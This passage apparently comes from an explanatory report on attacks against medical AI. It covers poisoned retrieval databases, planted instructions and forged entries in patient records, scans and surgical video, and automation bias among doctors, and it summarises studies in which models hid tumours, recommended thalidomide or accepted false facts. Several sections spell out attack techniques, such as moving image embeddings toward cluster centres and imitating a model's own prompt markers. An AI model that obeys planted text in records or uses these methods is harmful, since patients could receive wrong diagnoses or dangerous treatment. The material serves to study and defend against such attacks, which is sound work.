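similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the document's. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The system passes the few best matches to the model with the question.

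An attack therefore succeeds only if the search ranks the planted document above the genuine ones and the model relies on it even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. The chance of success is the chance that the search finds the document multiplied by the chance that the model then follows it.

Many earlier experiments assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance, which made it easy to get a planted entry retrieved. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They studied systems that compare a patient's image with a database of past images and pass the closest one, with its report or diagnosis, to the model. Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings form dense groups. The researchers sorted a sample of the database into 40 groups and planted one altered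 image for each. They used projected gradient descent, the attack described earlier for mammograms, to move each image's embedding towards the centre of its group, so that it would match many future patients. The 40 entries made up less than 1% of the database.

For the second hurdle, the researchers changed the text that accompanied each image. Crude errors often failed because the models either corrected them or refused to answer. Small changes worked better when they concerned points on which doctors might reasonably disagree, for example when the text gave a lower grade of severity, named a different disease that looks similar on the image, or recommended a longer wait before the next scan.

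The attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average across five models and several tasks. The results for three of the models on two tasks show where the harm fell. A score of 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect:

| Model and task | No database | Clean database | Poisoned database | Cases where the search found a planted entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, yes/no questions on chest X-rays | 61.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
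| Gemini 2.5, same task | 22.7 | 40.6 | 31.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude 4.5, same task | 0 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5, type of tissue in bowel cancer slides | 45.4 | 92.0 | 73.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5, same task | 54.3 | 90.5 | 76.8 | 9.8 |
| Claude 4.5, same task | 12.4 | 76.4 | 66.2 | 0 |

*The figures for the poisoned database are averages over two search models.*

In all six rows, the poisoned database still gave better results on average than no database. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would correctly conclude that the database was helping. But when the search found a planted entry, the models usually did worse than with no database, and two of them did no better than guessing on the tissue slides. GPT-5, the most accurate of the three on chest X-rays, also lost accuracy when the search returned a planted entry. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced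 them.

Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, gave models a poisoned passage directly with each multiple-choice exam question. An AI model wrote each passage to support a particular wrong answer, for example by citing an outdated guideline or reversing a warning about when a drug is unsafe. The researchers kept only passages that three AI judges considered subtly wrong, and medical reviewers confirmed that 93.9% of those they checked were plausible and supported a wrong answer. Models that took the passages at face value answered 33.3% of the questions correctly, down from 85.7%. False chains of reasoning, of the kind that one AI system might pass to another, reduced accuracy less, from 86.2% to 59.1%.

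DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model released in 2026, was somewhat more resistant. It answered 86.4% of the questions correctly without documents and 54.7% when given a poisoned passage. Telling such a model to ignore documents would protect it from false ones, but it would also lose the benefit of accurate ones. Genuine abstracts raised its accuracy on questions about published research from 48.1% to 69.7%. With Astute RAG, a method in which the model weighs documents against its own knowledge, accuracy reached 91.1% on the poisoned questions but only 54.8% on the research questions, so most of the benefit of the genuine abstracts was lost.

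Each of these exam questions came with a planted passage, whereas a real attacker would succeed only when the search found the planted document. If the search found it for 5% of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy would drop from 86.4% to 84.8%, which a hospital could easily mistake for normal variation.

AI systems that look for evidence on their own face the same problem with data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) asked three AI research agents to investigate questions such as whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all more recent than the models in the image study. The researchers altered copies of genuine datasets and put them on simulated public pages of real data-sharing sites. The agents retrieved an altered dataset in 84% of 450 runs and presented the false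 conclusion without caveat in 50%, or about six in ten of the runs in which they found the data. They flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs, and sometimes criticised the genuine dataset instead.

None of the five topics was medical, and medical agents may search more selective sources. But an agent comparing cancer drugs could also look for trial data in the same kind of open repository. The attack stopped working when Gyevnár and colleagues had the agents check where each dataset came from and whether it agreed with related ones, so the agents could spot the fraud but did not look for it unprompted.

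### Fraudulent papers and an invented disease

Much false medical evidence comes from people who have no interest in AI. Some researchers invent results to advance their careers, and predatory journals publish almost anything for a fee. The falsification is still deliberate. A single fraudulent paper can enter a model's training text, a fine-tuning dataset and a searchable library.

Saini and Saxena (2023), in *A Survey of Threats to Research Literature-dependent Medical AI Solutions*, describe how fraudulent papers get into PubMed and from there into medical AI. One common intermediate step is SemMedDB, a database of 96.3 million statements that software has extracted from research abstracts, such as "drug X treats disease Y". A doctor who reads a weak paper can see that it had few patients or appeared in a dubious journal, but a model given only the extracted statement has much less information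 for judging it. Saini and Saxena acknowledge that it is difficult to determine how much fraudulent research has reached AI systems or whether it has harmed patients.

Alber and colleagues, by contrast, treated PubMed as a safe source because of its quality control. That assumption is reasonable if an attacker wants to insert thousands of articles quickly, but less so if the attacker needs only a few papers on a rare condition. The database of facts they used to check answers also came from PubMed, so a false claim that was common enough there could pass the check.

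A false paper has more influence when there are few genuine papers on the same subject. Many trials have tested PARP inhibitors in women with BRCA1 variants, so a single invented study would do little to change Judith's treatment plan. For a patient with a rare combination of mutations, there may be only three or four case reports, and a false report could be the closest match to the doctor's question. Precision medicine divides patients into ever smaller groups, so more of them will have few genuine papers that apply to them.

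Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team posted two blog articles and two fake research papers about it in early 2024. The papers contained obvious jokes, including thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

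Developers usually stop collecting training text months before releasing a model, so at least some of these answers probably came from web searches. The models in the image study often corrected crude errors because they had learned the right answer in training. But no genuine source mentioned bixonimania, so there was no correct information to counter the fakes.

Replacing the chatbots of 2024 with newer ones has not fully solved the problem. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* in 2026 that bixonimania was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. By then, the hoax had also misled people. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, reports that three researchers in India cited the fake papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*,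 which later retracted their article. Until the retraction, even an AI system that accepted only peer-reviewed sources could have found the disease in them.

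## Planted instructions and false entries in prompts and patient records

An attacker can mislead a language model about one patient by adding a few lines to that patient's file, without publishing any false papers. This can work because the model reads the file whenever a doctor asks about the patient.

### Why a model can mistake data for orders

When Judith's oncologist asks for a treatment plan, the hospital's software assembles a prompt. It starts with the developer's instructions, for example to follow current guidelines and warn about drug interactions. The software then adds the oncologist's question and pastes in Judith's reports and notes. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens and calculates its answer one token at a time:

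P(answer) = P(a₁ | s, q, r) · P(a₂ | s, q, r, a₁) · …

Here s stands for the developer's instructions, q for the question, r for the record, and a₁ and a₂ for the first tokens of the answer. Each answer token depends on all three parts of the prompt, and the formula does not limit instructions to s and q. A sentence in the record that reads like an instruction can therefore change the answer, just as a sentence from the developer can.

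Well-built databases avoid this problem because the software sends the command and the patient's surname separately, so a surname that looks like a command is still treated as a surname. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say* that language models have no such formal separation. Ordinary data tampering can therefore become an injection attack, according to *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on AI workflows in health care.

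Developers mark where their instructions end and a document begins, and they train models to give pasted text less authority. These measures make a model less likely to follow planted instructions but don't rule it out, and an attacker can try to imitate the markers. Hauke and colleagues planted text in clinical documents to make Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, recommend the blood-pressure drug nifedipine. Without planted text, the model never recommended it. When the text was disguised as an internal prescribing note, the model recommended the drug in 35 of 50 cases, but 30 of the 50 answers revealed the attack by citing the note. When the text imitated the model's own markers, all 50 answers recommended nifedipine and none mentioned an instruction.

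In another test, the planted text made the model summarise hospital discharge letters in a reassuring tone and leave out the diseases. One summary omitted a kidney cancer and contained only general reassurance. Two physicians who judged a sample of the answers flagged almost none of these omissions. Doctors use summaries to avoid reading whole letters, so they could miss a cancer that the full letter names.

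### How the text gets in

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, in which the user's own message changes the model's behaviour, from indirect injection, in which the text is planted in material the model reads for the user, who may never see it. *MPIB* (2026), a set of test cases for medical prompt injection, includes indirect attacks in which false guideline updates reach the model through retrieval poisoning.

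Planted text can enter a patient's file in many other ways. An outside radiology practice may send Judith's images on a disc or through a shared server, and someone could write text into an image or its attached data. Her family doctor's referral letter may contain passages copied from older notes or other systems. Judith can type into an online form herself. Malicious software on a doctor's computer could also alter the prompt on its way to the model.

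None of these routes requires access to the model or its training data, and the effect is immediate. This is probably why *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for hospitals, describes indirect injection as often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools already in use.

### An instruction or a false fact

Suppose someone edits the referral letter in Judith's file. They could add an instruction to leave PARP inhibitors out of the treatment plan, which would be prompt injection. They could also write that an earlier test had found her BRCA1 variant harmless. This false entry contains no instruction, and a model that relies on it is using the patient's history as intended. Her oncologist would find the instruction bizarre but might well believe the false test result.

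Researchers often call both planted instructions and false entries prompt injection, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested the two separately in *The Model Knows Better*. They took questions from medical licensing exams and added a passage arguing for a wrong answer. Two kinds of passage gave the model an instruction, and six tried to persuade it. In one system, the best existing defence against each instruction stopped it. A note that attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen3.8-27B and 44% with Llama 3.3 70B, whichever existing defence was used.

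This system, MDAgents, can assign a case to several AI agents that discuss it before deciding. Every agent read the false note because it was in the record, so they could all make the same mistake instead of correcting each other. With Llama and no defence, attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against a single model (52.2%). With Qwen, the two rates were nearly the same.

Sakib and colleagues then asked each model to check the planted text it had followed against the patient's symptoms and test results. The models rejected the text in 84% to 89% of these cases. They could therefore recognise most of the false claims when asked to check them, but did not do so while answering the main question. But such a check works only if other findings contradict the claim. Nothing else in Judith's record would disprove a false BRCA1 result. Her mother's ovarian cancer makes a harmful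 variant more likely, but many women with such a family history don't carry one.

### Instructions hidden in cancer images

The first large test of prompt injection on medical images was Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. The researchers used images from 18 patients with conspicuous, confirmed cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of skin, views from inside the bowel or stomach, and stained tissue. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without a planted instruction to overlook the tumour. The instruction was in the text of the prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before. In 594 attacks, the share of tumours the models missed rose sharply:

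| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack (first column), these four models, all from 2024, missed between a sixth and two fifths of tumours that specialists considered obvious, so no hospital could have relied on them to read scans.

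Clusmann and colleagues also wrote the instruction in faint or tiny letters that a person would easily overlook. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, this worked about as well as large, clear text. For Claude 3 Opus, faint letters cut the miss rate under attack from 69% to 14%, which is below its miss rate with no attack. The most likely explanation is that the model could not read the faint text. If so, a later model that reads faint text better would lose this protection.

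Clusmann and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer for malicious content, and combining the two. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. They attribute this drop to the model's safety training, which is plausible. But an attack that works more than a quarter of the time is a serious danger in cancer diagnosis.

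### Dangerous advice from chatbots

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between a simulated patient and a chatbot. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea, and chose an unsuitable treatment for each. The treatments ranged from useless, such as red ginseng for diabetes, to potentially catastrophic, such as giving the pregnant woman thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. When the patient asked for a treatment, a program added hidden instructions to the message. In the most dangerous scenarios, invented studies or guidelines backed up these instructions. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's next recommendation was unsafe.

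The study included 216 dialogues, half of them controls without an attack. The attack succeeded in 102 of the other 108, or 94.4%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe advice in every attacked dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. The models gave the unsafe advice in only 4 of the 108 control dialogues. In 69.4% of the attacked dialogues, the unsafe advice persisted two messages later, after the patient had asked about safety.

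These were small, cheap models, so in October 2025 Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario with the leading models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. This shows that the safeguards could fail in an extreme case, but 15 runs of one scenario don't establish how often they would fail in general.

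The follow-up also assumed that malicious code in the user's browser had intercepted the first message and added hidden instructions to it. The model would receive these as part of the user's message, and it is designed to follow user requests. An attacker with that much control over the browser could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen, even if the injection failed. A successful injection would still have the advantage that the model would produce fluent arguments for the bad advice when the patient asked questions.

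*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that only 11 had used situations that could plausibly arise in ordinary clinical work. It lists Clusmann's study and an earlier version of Lee's among the others because both involve deliberate deception. Almost any security test would fail that standard, since attackers have no reason to keep to ordinary clinical situations. The review is still useful for interpreting the 94.4% success rate, which describes attacks that have already reached the model. The risk to a patient also depends on how often anyone manages to plant the text, and no study has measured that.

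### False displays in surgical video

Developers hope that AI will watch the camera video from keyhole surgery for bleeding or objects left in the body. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on eight tasks, using 100 short clips. They either added a false statement to the written question or placed a label in the corner of the video. The label looked like the output of another detection system, such as a report that it had found no bleeding.

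| Model | No attack | False statement in question | Label in first frame only | Label throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

*Accuracy across all tasks. The researchers ran the tests in February 2026 on models released in 2024 and 2025.*

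Zhang and colleagues call these attacks prompt injection, although the labels contained false statements rather than instructions. The models relied on the labels over the video. In clips without bleeding, a label reporting bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected and occasionally flagged that the label did not match the video.

Because a surgeon might notice a prominent label that contradicted the operation, the researchers also disguised the false message as a routine equipment reading. In clips with bleeding, either version reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%. The disguised version was less effective against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 93% of the time with it and 77% with the prominent one.

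Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed results. The researchers told them to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. Under attack, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67%, lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%, and made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures come from only ten bleeding clips, each run three times, so the drop for o4-mini-high amounts to about four answers. That model also did slightly worse with step-by-step reasoning when there was no attack (73% instead of 80%), so the attack may not explain the whole drop.

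The models also made more mistakes in the intermediate steps when under attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the false label distorts how a model perceives the scene, rather than only overriding its final decision. This may be right, but the evidence is what the models wrote about the scene, and a model influenced by the label could also write a description to fit it.

### False statements in clinical notes

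An experiment suggests that language models accept false medical claims far more often in hospital notes than in online forum posts. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 as *Mapping LLM Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation Across Clinical Notes and Social Media*. According to Science-Based Medicine, a website run by doctors and scientists, the models accepted 46% of false claims in discharge notes but only 9% of those written like Reddit posts. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, and one small model accepted as many as 64%.

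Science-Based Medicine describes the discharge notes and forum posts as the same claims in two styles, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group behind the study, describes different claims. The researchers added one invented recommendation to each real discharge note, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, while the forum material came from health myths already circulating on Reddit. A model has probably seen many corrections of a common myth during training and none of a newly invented recommendation, so the style of the text may explain only part of the gap. Reports of the study's size also differ, with 20 models in Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and nine in Mount Sinai's press release.

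Two later studies better separate the effect of a false claim from that of its source. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a single false sentence to medical questions and varied whether it came from a patient, from an authority such as a guideline or discharge note, or from no named source. Average accuracy across 11 model versions, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. False sentences attributed to an authority overturned 69.5% of the answers that had been correct. Medical knowledge did little to protect the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the original questions (83.5% against 81.3%), but the false sentences overturned 65.0% of its correct answers, compared with 36.1% of GPT-5.4's.

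*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 of these questions and added a simpler attack, a bare statement that a particular wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after the bare statement and 21% of the time after invented evidence. The source of the statement made a larger difference. The statement raised the share of answers that chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority and by 4 when it was attributed to a patient.

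Some deference to doctors' notes is reasonable, since a discharge letter is usually more reliable than a patient's guess about the diagnosis. But an attacker can attribute a false claim to a doctor's note. A false claim can also gain authority by accident as it passes through a record. If Judith says at an appointment that she thinks her gene test was clear, note-taking software might record a negative test, and the next doctor might copy that into a referral. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe diagnostic errors that spread this way from note to note until they look like established history.

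A single false sentence is a harsh test because the model has only its own knowledge to weigh against it. Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a true statement supporting the right answer along with false statements supporting all the others. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as without any added statements, although 18.7% of previously correct answers still became wrong. Patients with long, well-documented histories may therefore be less exposed than the 38.0% figure suggests. The risk is greater when one entry is the only source for an important fact, as a genetic test often is.

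### Have newer models become harder to fool?

Resistance to planted instructions has improved considerably, at least in Anthropic's models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a general test run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers make repeated attempts. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's later model Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. When Opus 5 operated a web browser, every attack in 129 test scenarios failed.

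Even if a model resists the attacks in all 129 test scenarios, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as about 2%, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated ordinary software through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. A hospital assistant that reads notes, opens scans and orders tests would need to be evaluated separately.

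There seems to be no published test of medical prompt injection on the leading models from the second half of 2026. General injection tests measure whether a model obeys a planted order, so they reveal little about whether it accepts false facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from earlier in 2026, still accepted many false facts. More training against injection may not help much here, because a false BRCA1 result in Judith's referral letter contains no order for the model to refuse. A competent forgery would read exactly like a genuine result, and only the laboratory's original report could expose it.

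## How a corrupted output becomes a wrong treatment

A corrupted output harms a patient only if someone acts on it. The danger depends on the kind of error and on who, if anyone, checks the result before treatment.

### Six kinds of failure and the checks on them

| Failure | Example in Judith's care | Check that could catch it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | Her mammogram appears clear | Biopsy of the lump, the next screening | A woman without symptoms gets no biopsy |
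| False disease | A forged mammogram shows a tumour | Biopsy before surgery | Someone has also swapped the tissue samples |
| Wrong subtype | The report says her tumour does not respond to hormones, so she gets no hormone-blocking drug | A repeat test on the stored tissue | The result looks plausible, so nobody repeats the test |
| Wrong drug | The plan leaves out a PARP inhibitor or adds a drug that interacts with it | Pharmacist, meeting of specialists | The pharmacist sees the drugs ordered, not those left out |
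| Wrong dose | The plan doubles the dose of a drug | Dose limits in pharmacy software, blood tests | The dose is normal for most people but wrong for her |
| Harm confined to one group | A model misses cancers mainly in women like her | Error rates for each group | Each case looks like an ordinary mistake |

Errors that omit a finding are often harder to catch than errors that add one. A pathologist and a surgeon must be convinced that a forged tumour is real before anyone operates, but they may never see the case if a real tumour is hidden.

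To catch the error, a check also has to use different data from the corrupted step. A biopsy can reveal that a mammogram was wrong because it examines the tissue itself, while a second reading would rely on the same forged image. If Judith's record contains a false BRCA1 result, a pharmacist's review won't catch it, because the pharmacist will compare the treatment plan with that same result and find that they match.

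Detecting harm confined to one group requires comparing error rates between groups, because checking a single patient can't reveal it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) describes an experiment that targeted 17 groups of patients, defined by age, sex or both. For one group at a time, the researchers changed between 5% and 100% of the group's pneumonia labels in the training data to "no finding", so that the model would learn to miss the disease in that group.

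### How often doctors follow wrong advice

For most medical AI, the main check on an output is the doctor who reads it, but doctors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over their own judgement or other evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of the effect from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each shown with a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

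Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its supposed source. Radiologists rated the "AI" advice lower in quality, but this made no difference to their diagnoses. When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians made the wrong diagnosis both times. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the advice both times.

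*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms had been wrongly read by software as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. If both figures are shares of all the wrong readings, more than half of the accepted errors did not lead to wrong treatment.

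A trial in ordinary medical practice seems more reassuring, but its result is weak evidence of what physicians would do with a corrupted assessment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. They take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed.

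Treatment results could also expose a corrupted system, because patients would not respond as it predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were false, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others, and judged it more effective in the first group.

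In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, yet the physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for one group and 47 for the other. Because the disease and drug were invented, the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the labels against, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some deference was reasonable. A doctor treating a familiar disease might do better, but one treating a real patient with a rare mutation may also have little experience to go on.

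### When the AI argues for the wrong treatment

A language model can also generate arguments for its advice when a doctor questions it. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. The 225 physicians in the study came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, and all worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. They used an AI model to help them make a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions in anonymised cases.

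Without knowing it, each physician used the model under two conditions. In one, the researchers had instructed it to steer the physician towards the correct options. In the other, they had instructed it to steer the physician towards harmful ones. A consensus of experts had decided in advance which options were correct and which were harmful. The experiment covered 2,485 such decisions:

| Outcome | Model instructed to help | Model instructed to mislead |
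|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

After statistical adjustment, the misleading instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

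The researchers gave the model its instructions directly and altered no data, so the experiment simulates a corrupted system but does not test data poisoning or false records. The closest real equivalent would be a model with a planted instruction that remains active throughout a conversation. A poisoned mammogram model can only give a false score, and the 49% is weak evidence of how often a radiologist would accept it.

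The comparison also makes the effect look larger than it would be against unaided doctors. The "helpful" model steered physicians towards answers that experts had already approved, which no ordinary product could do. Without AI, physicians might have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time. At the bedside, they could also examine the patient and ask a colleague. Even so, a rate of 49% is far too high for a hospital to rely on its doctors' expertise alone for protection.

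### Inserted errors and the order of advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of physicians using a chatbot that makes occasional mistakes, a more familiar problem than a chatbot designed to mislead. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

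About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The flawed-advice group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted drop in correct first choices for those cases was about twice as large, or nearly 37 points.

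The course on AI did not prevent this, but a specific warning may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw how accurate the chatbot had been in tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The traffic light might be less useful against a forged record, because a false gene test could mislead all three models as well.

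The timing of the advice also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred more. But the physicians also deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion.

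This seems to conflict with Barrit and colleagues, who found that experience gave no clear protection. The difference in tasks may explain this. A physician can compare an explanation of a skin condition with the photograph, and the skin tool was not steering anyone towards a chosen mistake.

A wrong AI answer can mislead even doctors who have already made their own diagnosis. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after seeing the AI's answer. When that answer was wrong, some doctors gave up a correct judgement for an incorrect one. Correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct choices of treatment or referral by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

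Legal risk may give doctors another reason to defer to AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers found physicians who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

### From recommendations to harmed patients

A simple formula combines these steps:

harmed patients = N · c · f · (1 − s)

The number of harmed patients is N × c × f × (1 − s), where N is the number of patients, c is the share who receive a corrupted recommendation, f is the share of those recommendations that doctors follow, and s is the share of the resulting prescriptions that a pharmacy check stops. Suppose a health system treats 10,000 patients and 1% of them receive a corrupted recommendation. If doctors follow 49% of these recommendations and pharmacists stop half of the resulting prescriptions, about 25 patients are harmed (10,000 × 0.01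 × 0.49 × 0.5 = 24.5).

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 1% is invented, since nobody has measured how often manipulation occurs in practice. Each patient receives one recommendation.
- The 49% comes from Barrit and colleagues, so it assumes that real doctors with real patients would behave as they did in the experiment, and that the corrupted system would be as persuasive as a model instructed to mislead.
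- The pharmacy's success rate of one half is also invented. It assumes that every error is a prescription a pharmacist can recognise as wrong, and that the errors which deceive doctors are no harder for pharmacists to spot than any others.
- Every wrong prescription that gets past the pharmacy harms the patient, no later check stops it, and none of the doctors would have made the same mistake without the corrupted advice.

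Changing one assumption at a time can halve or double the result:

| Situation | Doctors follow | Pharmacy stops | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 49% | 50% | About 25 |
| Doctors accept errors as often as in the electrocardiogram study | 25% | 50% | About 12 |
| The recommendation leaves out a drug the patient needs | 49% | 0% | 49 |
| No doctor reviews the recommendation | 100% | 50% | 50 |

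The result would also be worse for patients whose treatment requires many decisions. In the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, 84% of physicians made at least one harmful decision with the misleading model, although each made only a handful of decisions with it.

### False readings and insulin doses

Some systems act with little or no review of each decision. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that measures their glucose every few minutes and sends the readings to an app. The app predicts future levels and calculates an insulin dose. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) explains that the app then either displays the dose or sends it straight to a pump.

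A basic correction dose of insulin is the measured glucose level minus the target, divided by how much one unit lowers the level. Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 millimoles per litre, the target is 6 and one unit lowers glucose by 2.5. The right dose is 0.4 units. If someone changes the reading to 12, the dose becomes 2.4 units, which would bring the true level down to about 1. Anything below 3.9 is too low, and a level of 1 can kill. Real controllers give insulin in smaller steps and account for earlier doses, but they would keep receiving false readings while the true level fell.

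*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated attacks of this kind on data from people with type 1 diabetes. The attacker tried to make a model predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low, but could alter only the sensor's readings and had to keep them within the range found in real patients. When the true level was normal, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time in some patients, but in others only 67.4% of the time when they were fasting and 44.2% after meals. The team used a published research model because the makers of such apps often keep their models secret.

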